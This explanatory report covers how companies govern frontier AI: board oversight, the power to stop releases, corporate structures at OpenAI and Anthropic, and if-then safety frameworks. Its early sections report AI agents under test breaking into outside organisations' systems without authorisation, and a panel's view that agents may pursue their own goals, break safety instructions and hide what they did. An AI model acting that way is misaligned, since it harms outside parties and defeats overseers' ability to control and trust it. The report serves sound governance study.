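# How business and technology leaders can govern advanced AI: boards, safety commitments and industry cooperation

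## What companies decide about advanced AI, and why they decide it early

Corporate governance of advanced AI is the set of rules, offices and agreements through which companies decide how to build and use the most capable AI systems. It determines who may approve or stop a model's release, which tests must come first, what a supplier must tell its customers, and what companies promise one another or a government. So far, the law covers only a small part of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

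### The companies and their systems

A *developer* is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A *deployer* is a company or public body that uses AI models made by others in its own work, such as an insurer that sorts claims with one or a hospital that uses one to draft letters to patients. Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more widely, for anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI, which would include an insurer that tunes a bought model on its own files. The narrower sense is more useful for governance, because only the company that trains a model can withhold it from everyone. Deployers, which are far more numerous, control where a model is used and what it may access.

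A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, so a rule that names this year's frontier models will miss next year's. An *AI agent* is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction. When a chatbot drafts a payment order, a clerk still has to send it, which gives the company a human check it didn't have to plan. An agent with access to the bank account can send the order itself, so the company has to decide beforehand which payments need a person's approval.

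*Transformative capabilities* are AI abilities great enough to change the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. There is no agreed test for when a model has them, but models are clearly becoming more capable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", so the figures are not directly comparable. In mathematics, models have gone from winning olympiad medals to solving famous open problems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models already produced most of the code at major AI companies, and that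 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how real a threat frontier models pose to cybersecurity.

Outsiders notice when a company releases a new model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who holds authority over frontier AI, describe that release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Staff have already chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A board that first hears of a model when it is ready for release has missed most of the decisions it might have wanted to change. Companies that deploy AI make similar small choices, such as which accounts an agent can open or who reads its work before a customer does. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask a hospital or factory the same questions as a developer, because they expect any harm to occur first where the AI is used.

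### Why preparation comes first

Boards, contracts and testing capacity take months or years to put in place, while models change within months. Shareholders usually elect directors once a year, and few candidates can interpret a report on a model's dangerous capabilities. A customer can ask a supplier for the right to test a model or return to an older version during negotiations, but it has little bargaining power after signing a two-year contract. A testing team needs people, computers and some past results for comparison. A company that waits for a worrying model before it starts preparing will still be recruiting testers when its staff are already using the model.

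Events in 2026 showed what can go wrong when companies start late. Between May and July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no person directing the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. After these break-ins, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case in September.

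The meaning of the OpenAI case is disputed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, offered two readings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The milder one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices while safeguards fell behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel focused on the model and neglected the company. They argue that it treated corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and sidelined corporate liability, a long-established remedy.

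The dispute matters a good deal for what governments should do next, but less for a company's board. Even if the company cannot yet explain why its agents did something, it controls the network they ran on and decides how quickly someone investigates unusual traffic.

Still, there is a serious case against acting early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Amodei gives much the same reason for Anthropic's earlier preference for disclosure over binding rules. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could have produced pointless paperwork and missed the worst of them. But this objection applies more to legislatures than to companies, because a board can rewrite an internal rule at its next meeting.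 Much of the preparation also does not require predicting the danger correctly. For example, it is useful to have a person with the authority to switch a system off, whatever has gone wrong with it.

### How fast change will come

How early companies need to decide depends on how fast AI advances. For over a decade, AI systems have gained more general ability as computing power has increased. Amodei argues that if this continues for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he compares the effect on policy to that of nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution. Congress can take several years to act, so on this timetable a law that legislators start drafting today may pass after the AI it was meant to govern has arrived. Amodei runs a company whose value rests on such expectations, which is a reason to look for other evidence but not to dismiss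 his argument.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Unlike Amodei, they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years and somebody has to work out whether drug testing can safely become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier form of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

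If AI can automate AI research, progress might become too fast for any institution to keep up with. Kapoor and colleagues take this prospect seriously but see a "growing chasm" between how models perform on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it covers only the agents tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the exercise as models improve.

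Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, a company gains less time than it might think. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outsiders during testing, before any customer had to reorganise anything, so slow adoption did not protect those outsiders. Adoption is also not slow everywhere. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Kapoor and colleagues' view may even demand more of deployers, because it places the hard work of creating new procedures, retraining staff and preparing to recover from system failures inside their own organisations.

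### From internal rule to law

A company that wants to prepare can choose from several tools, which range roughly from rules it can adopt and drop by itself to duties it cannot escape.

| Instrument | Invented example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | No agent makes a payment without a named manager's approval | The company's own managers and board, who can also change the rule |
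| Public pledge | A developer promises to let outsiders test its next model | Nobody directly. Staff, customers and investors can make a breach costly, and authorities may act if the promise misled buyers or investors |
| Contract | A supplier must give a hospital notice before it changes a model | The other party, through a court or an arbitrator |
| Industry standard | Companies in one industry agree on a method for testing agents | The body that runs the standard, by expelling a member or withdrawing a certificate; buyers, by refusing to do without it |
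| Law | Developers must report serious incidents | Regulators and courts, within their own territory |

Most of what developers have done so far is on the second rung. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. The safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will detect and manage catastrophic risks began as voluntary commitments, and the accord that six US companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is also one. That month Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI matched the promise. Companies can work on several rungs at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), for example, presents proposed principles for legislation alongside steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

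The best argument for starting with the early steps is that they can be taken quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce the steps to publication, contract and law, and for now they ask only for publication. Next week, without anyone's agreement, a developer could publish who has the power to stop a system, and doing so would reveal nothing about its models. A contract can then give that power to an outsider, and a law can make the arrangement last. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty older mechanisms and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among the supervised banks and later became binding by statute. The comparison is encouraging, but examples like this are ones that lasted, so they cannot show how many first rules failed.

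An internal rule or a pledge is also weak because the people it restrains can withdraw it, and they will feel the most pressure to do so when a rival is about to get ahead.

### Why developers find it hard to slow down alone

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's call to slow down drew unusual agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk can keep up. It also argues that a commercial "race to the bottom", in which competitors keep cutting precautions to gain an advantage, makes the dangers worse. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their agreement raises the question of why they had not slowed down already.

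Economists would call this a *collective action problem*, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to pause work on a more capable model or race ahead, and neither can make the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for Alder and then for Birch.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
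|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for Alder by 1 either way, so Alder does not need to guess what Birch will do. Birch faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without greed or bad faith.

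A promise to pause helps only if breaking it carries a large enough penalty. Suppose Alder would lose public trust worth half a point by breaking its promise. Alder would still race, because racing gets it 3.5 rather than 3 if Birch pauses, and 0.5 rather than 0 if Birch races. A penalty above 1, if it is certain to be applied, makes pausing better whatever Birch does. With a penalty of 2, for example, racing gets Alder 2 rather than 3 if Birch pauses, and minus 1 rather than 0 if Birch races. If Birch faces the same penalty, both pause and each gets 3. If only Alder faces it, Alder pauses, Birch races, and Alder gets 0.

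Internal rules do not change a rival's payoffs, and pledges change them only through reputation. Contracts, standards and laws can carry a penalty large enough to matter. Karpf (2026) makes the same point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that regulation shapes market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

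The example's first assumption, that the two companies are equal, does not hold for real developers. A developer that is ahead may gain from a pause that keeps every company in its current position. One that has borrowed heavily against future sales may lose far more than a point by stopping, so restraining it would take a correspondingly higher penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

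The example also assumes that anyone can see whether a company has paused. Training happens inside data centres, and a developer could stop releasing models but keep improving them. If an inspector catches a racer only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 rather than 1 to have the same average effect.

The numbers are also judgements. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for hidden flaws in its models' aims, has put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Someone who believes that may think 4 is far too high a value for racing alone. If the value were 2, Alder would rather pause, as long as it was confident that Birch would pause as well. The two companies would then need a reliable way to check on each other more than they would need a fine.

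Finally, the example includes no third country. A developer beyond the reach of the penalty could race while Alder and Birch both paused, and fear of that can undo an agreement between them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. They are less pessimistic, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

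## Boards, company structure and the power to stop a release

Developers can slow down together only if someone inside each company can hold a model back. That person is usually the chief executive, who also has strong commercial reasons to release it. Directors can overrule a chief executive, but they depend on executives for most of what they know about a model.

### How a release decision moves up a company

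Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one of the fuller public accounts of the process. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

At Anthropic, staff who specialise in each kind of risk assess the models and draft a report. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with deployment or further development. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most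 of the company's directors.

| Who | What they know | How they can object | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | The raw results and their own doubts about them | In the draft, or by reporting a breach of the policy | No |
| Internal reviewers | The draft and the evidence for it | In written comments to the executives | No |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The draft, the comments and any outside feedback | By withholding approval | Yes |
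| Board | The report, the comments and the decision, usually afterwards | By questioning the executives | Yes, through its general authority over them, if it acts in time |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same papers as the board | By advising the company or replacing directors | Only through the directors it elects |

The order changes if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar dangers. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. This exception is sensible because a company in a race will find that argument especially tempting.

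The timetable is a weaker point, because Risk Reports do not accompany every model. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a discussion of what has changed. The policy does not require executives to show this discussion to the board first, so directors could learn the details at the same time as customers.

At OpenAI, staff on a Safety Advisory Group review the test results and make a recommendation, which the company's leaders can override. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, recommends removing the leaders' power to override. OpenAI also has a safety committee above the executives. In both companies, then, the people who know most about a model can only advise, and directors have to seek out that advice or wait for an executive to pass it on.

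### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts have developed a *duty of oversight*. Directors must make a good-faith effort to learn of serious problems inside the company, above all breaches of the law. The duty goes back to *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company charged over payments to doctors who referred patients to it.

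A shareholder who sues under *Caremark* has to show that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or had such a system and knowingly ignored the problems it reported. Both amount to bad faith, and carelessness is not enough. This matters because most company charters excuse directors from paying damages for careless mistakes, but Delaware law does not let a charter excuse bad faith.

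The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must first give specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not make that decision impartially. Most suits fail at this stage. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

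In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, for failing to oversee food safety. Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Company records inspected by the shareholder showed no board committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report bad results to the board. Managers had received worrying test results for years, while the board's minutes recorded mostly good news. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, so the board needed its own way of monitoring it. Following the regulator's rules at factory level did not satisfy that duty. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable.

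In 2021 another Delaware court allowed a similar claim to proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The parties settled for $237.5 million.

Dangerous-capability tests are arguably as central to a frontier developer as listeria tests are to an ice-cream maker. A developer's board would be exposed to legal claims if it had no committee or schedule for them and no rule for reporting bad results upwards. Since 2023 Delaware courts have applied the duty of oversight to senior officers as well, so an officer who knowingly failed to report or act on alarming results could face a claim.

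The duty has limits that matter for AI. Courts have been more willing to act when directors ignored legal requirements than when they misjudged a business risk, and most AI precautions are still voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, gives shareholders a stronger basis for a claim. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it costs the company money. Directors who hear a grave warning, discuss it honestly and approve the release anyway have probably met the duty. *Caremark* is therefore useful mainly for getting information to the board, and what the board does with that information depends more on the directors' aims than on the duty.

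The charter of a *public benefit corporation* commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

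Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can also refuse a profitable release, because courts seldom second-guess an honest business decision. But they would normally defend the refusal as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse a release even if they admit that shareholders will lose money.

The law permits such a refusal but does not require it. A court will uphold the balance that directors strike if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce the duty to strike that balance. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need to hold either 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could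 meet that threshold, but many seem unlikely to sue because a company had released too much.

### OpenAI: a board with full legal power

In November 2023, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors did not elect any of the non-profit's directors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

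The directors' complaint was about information, which any decision to stop a release depends on. They were not trying to stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that concern about product safety or the pace of development was not the cause. One of the directors, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Former directors also testified that Altman had misled them, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. They testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and lost before a federal jury in May 2026.

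OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when the board created it in May 2024, but left that September. Under the terms the attorneys general obtained, the committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own thresholds. When directors of the business decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. On paper, this is stricter than the balance Anthropic's directors must strike.

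The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board and attended the company's board as an observer. Almost all the other directors sat on both boards at the time of the reorganisation, so neither board was likely to be much of a check on the other. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever held back a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

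### Anthropic: a trust and seven founders

Anthropic divides control between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven co-founders. The trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, enough to elect the remaining three directors. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its public shareholders split the other 49.9 per cent, so the co-founders can always outvote them. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but neither has a general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

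If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Unlike the trust's power, the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trustees choose their own successors, who serve renewable one-year terms. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The criticism seems fair as a description of the trustees' careers, but it matters less if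 they use their power to elect directors who understand the models.

A trustee who thought a model too dangerous could not directly forbid its release. Anthropic states in its filing that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees could warn the directors, who could instruct the chief executive. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the four they elect and hope that the new ones acted in time. This might work against a reckless strategy that took a year to unfold, but it would be slow against a release only days away.

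A trust entitled to elect most of a board's directors can also lack a majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the board's membership in early October. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, when a director resigned, so the trust had elected only three of the six remaining directors. Two of the other three were founders, and the chief executive could break a tie. For several months, the trust therefore lacked the majority provided for in the charter, though the trustees could have changed this by filling the seat.

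### Google DeepMind and SpaceX: less separation

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so it has no trust or foundation above it. Alphabet's board has formal authority over its executives but also oversees a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud service. The Future of Life Institute found it "unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership", and recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer.

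The experts relied on public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, so a body with this power might exist without their knowledge. But keeping it secret would defeat much of its purpose. An employee with a serious worry needs to know who can act on it, and an outsider cannot ask whether a body has ever used a power that the company has not disclosed.

Musk has a claim to about 42 per cent of the profits of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, but holds more than 80 per cent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). He could stop a release within minutes, but no other shareholder could force him to. SpaceX also moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware ruling in *Caremark* does not bind its directors. Founder control can protect a company from impatient investors, but at SpaceX that protection depends on Musk's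 judgment.

### A test for the power to say no

Companies can describe committees and procedures at length without showing that anyone has ever used them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that would make this harder. When a developer explains who can stop a system, its answer must contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, since nobody can ask a job title or a committee afterwards why it said yes
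- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will
- a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that the company has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that it has done neither.

Anthropic is a good test case because it has published so much. Two sources are its policy and the founders' letter to investors, which Vonk (2026) describes in *Anthropic goes public*.

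| The test asks for | What Anthropic has published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, by title. Dario Amodei is publicly the chief executive, but the policy does not name the officer or settle what happens if the two disagree | Partly met |
| A date | 24 February 2026 | Met |
| A number | Deadlines for reports and reviews, but no promise to count the decisions that staff challenged, changed or stopped | Not met |
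| A used or tested stop | The founders' example of a model that they first held back from wide release because its cyber capabilities had gone too far | Partly met |

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a response that lacks any of the four elements as no answer, so Anthropic fails. That seems harsh on a company that has disclosed more than most, though it could easily fix the problem by adding a name and a yearly count.

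Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted the release of a model, which is real evidence that the company will sometimes hold one back. But the executives made that choice themselves, so it doesn't show people outside the company's leadership what would happen if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board, did not.

A badly run company could also pass the test by naming a junior manager as the owner and rehearsing a stop on a model that nobody wanted to release. Rosenbacke and colleagues address some of this. They want the named person to be senior, and they want the decision to be challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops might come from a vigilant supervisor or from careless earlier work. They consider the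 number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

### What a board needs in practice

A director who meets the executives a few times a year cannot follow hundreds of technical decisions, but can make sure that the important ones reach the board early, in a form that a non-specialist can question.

The most useful appointment is probably a risk officer who does not depend on the chief executive. Banking has a tested version of this role, in which Federal Reserve rules make the chief risk officer of a large US bank report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The equivalent officer at an AI developer could call the committee's chair without asking permission, would meet the directors without other executives present, and could be dismissed only with the board's agreement. Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a say over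 releases but none of these protections. Creating a board risk committee is a modest step, and the White House accord sets its signatories a deadline for having one.

The officer's reports should come on a fixed schedule and include bad news by default. A useful report on a new model would list its new capabilities, the tests staff did not finish, and the objections executives overruled, with their reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest also reporting how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two can reveal what they call "review debt", which arises when a company starts on the next model before it has resolved serious questions about the last. The comparison does not measure safety, since a long review can be a poor one.

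Boards need to hear about serious incidents before their next quarterly meeting. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had been doing in 2026, so a board that met in April and July could have missed the whole episode. One remedy is to require staff to report certain events, such as an agent reaching an outside network, to the committee's chair within a day or two, even if nobody yet understands them. Directors would get some false alarms, but that is acceptable.

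At least one board member has to be able to tell when an executive's answer is evasive, though not every director needs to be a machine-learning researcher. Vas Narasimhan, whom Anthropic's trust appointed in April 2026, for example, runs Novartis, a drug company, and drug companies cannot sell a product before it passes trials. A board without any technical member will depend on the executives whose decisions it is reviewing. It can reduce that dependence by hiring its own advisers or taking reports directly from outside auditors.

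These measures fail if the people who see a problem are afraid to report it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. By contrast, in May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned, a practice it then dropped. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

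Anthropic's policy has several of the right features. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. The company promises to protect people who report, and not to use non-disparagement terms to silence safety concerns. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Including those is valuable because otherwise the managers who dismiss a complaint would also decide whether directors hear of it.

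These channels cover breaches of the policy, but a tester may believe that the company is about to make a terrible mistake while following every rule. California's law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to let staff who work on critical safety risks anonymously report a serious danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a rule. The developer must update the person who made the report each month and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

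### Can investors and key staff override the structure?

Sceptics doubt that any of these arrangements would survive a real conflict, and the short record is not encouraging. Gioino, reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guardians at OpenAI lost their conflict within a week. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the ice-cream maker's social mission, but in 2022 it sold the Israeli business over that board's objections.

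People have doubted the power of Anthropic's trust almost since it was created. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the company had not published enough for anyone to be sure. In the company's charter from before the listing, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, but suspected that the unpublished trust agreement contained one. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

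The listing has changed who could override the trust. An outside investor who buys Anthropic's shares today has very little power to do so. Much more power lies with the founders and staff, who also own stock whose value depends on continued growth. They may well care more about safety than a typical fund manager does, but the trust is most needed when they are wrong.

Investors without votes have other leverage. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply its chips and computing power. Zinner points out that their contracts with Anthropic govern when the company can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, although this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. A board deciding whether to hold back a major model will know that the company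 still has to pay for its data centres.

These structures can still be useful. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage over its reorganisation. They used it in 2025, two years after the non-profit's board lost its fight with Altman, to secure the safety committee's power to halt a release. A conventional company would not have had to negotiate with them over a reorganisation.

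The directors who lost in 2023 gave staff and investors only one vague sentence of explanation, and employees had little reason to side with people they hardly knew against a chief executive they trusted. A board would have a much better chance of keeping the staff on its side if it could point to a failed test and to a rule, agreed months earlier, about what must happen after such a failure.

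## Safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capabilities

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on catastrophic risks, which sets rules before the company needs them. Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections ready before going further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

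### From a feared catastrophe to a decision

The work starts with a *threat model*, a description of one way a catastrophe could happen. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the pausing example, worries that a small criminal gang could use its model to black out a city. Its staff would break the attack into stages, such as finding a flaw in the grid's software, writing code to exploit it and staying hidden long enough to do damage. They would then ask which stage stops gangs like this today. If few criminals can write the code, a model that could write it for them would remove the main obstacle.

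Alder can turn that finding into a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a model must have stated safeguards. The threshold might be the ability to find and exploit a serious flaw in a power company's control software without an expert's help.

Testers then try to find out how much the model could do if someone misused it. They often use a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, give it suitable tools and let it try many times. Researchers call this *elicitation*. If testers do it badly, the model will look safer than it is.

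Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment, because a test produces a score while the threshold describes a real-world effect. A model that completes 70 per cent of practice computer break-ins may or may not be able to help a gang black out a city. A cautious company acts before it is sure the model has reached the threshold, since a better tool or a cleverer user could get more out of the model than the testers did.

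If the model has reached the threshold or come close to it, Alder has to apply safeguards. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model. For example, a *classifier* is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Other safeguards protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Executives then decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The company reports the results and the reasons for its decision, usually in a *system card* published with the model.

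METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, include them all.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight from inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
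| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

These counts include any promise that appears in the document, however weak. The lowest count is the most worrying. A company that tests half-heartedly can easily keep its other promises because it will never learn that a model has crossed a threshold.

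### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use this design but disagree about which dangers it should cover. The table describes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and the versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that METR compared in December 2025. *Misaligned* AI pursues aims its developer did not intend.

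| | Anthropic, Version 3.4 | OpenAI, Version 2 | Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated machine-learning research; misaligned AI |
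| Thresholds | Four, two of them for weapons | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined by the board and the trust if the case leans on rivals' risks | The company's leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can halt a release | An internal governance body, which reviews the case for safety |
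| What the company publishes | System cards, a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | System cards | Model cards and, for some models, a separate report on the framework's tests |

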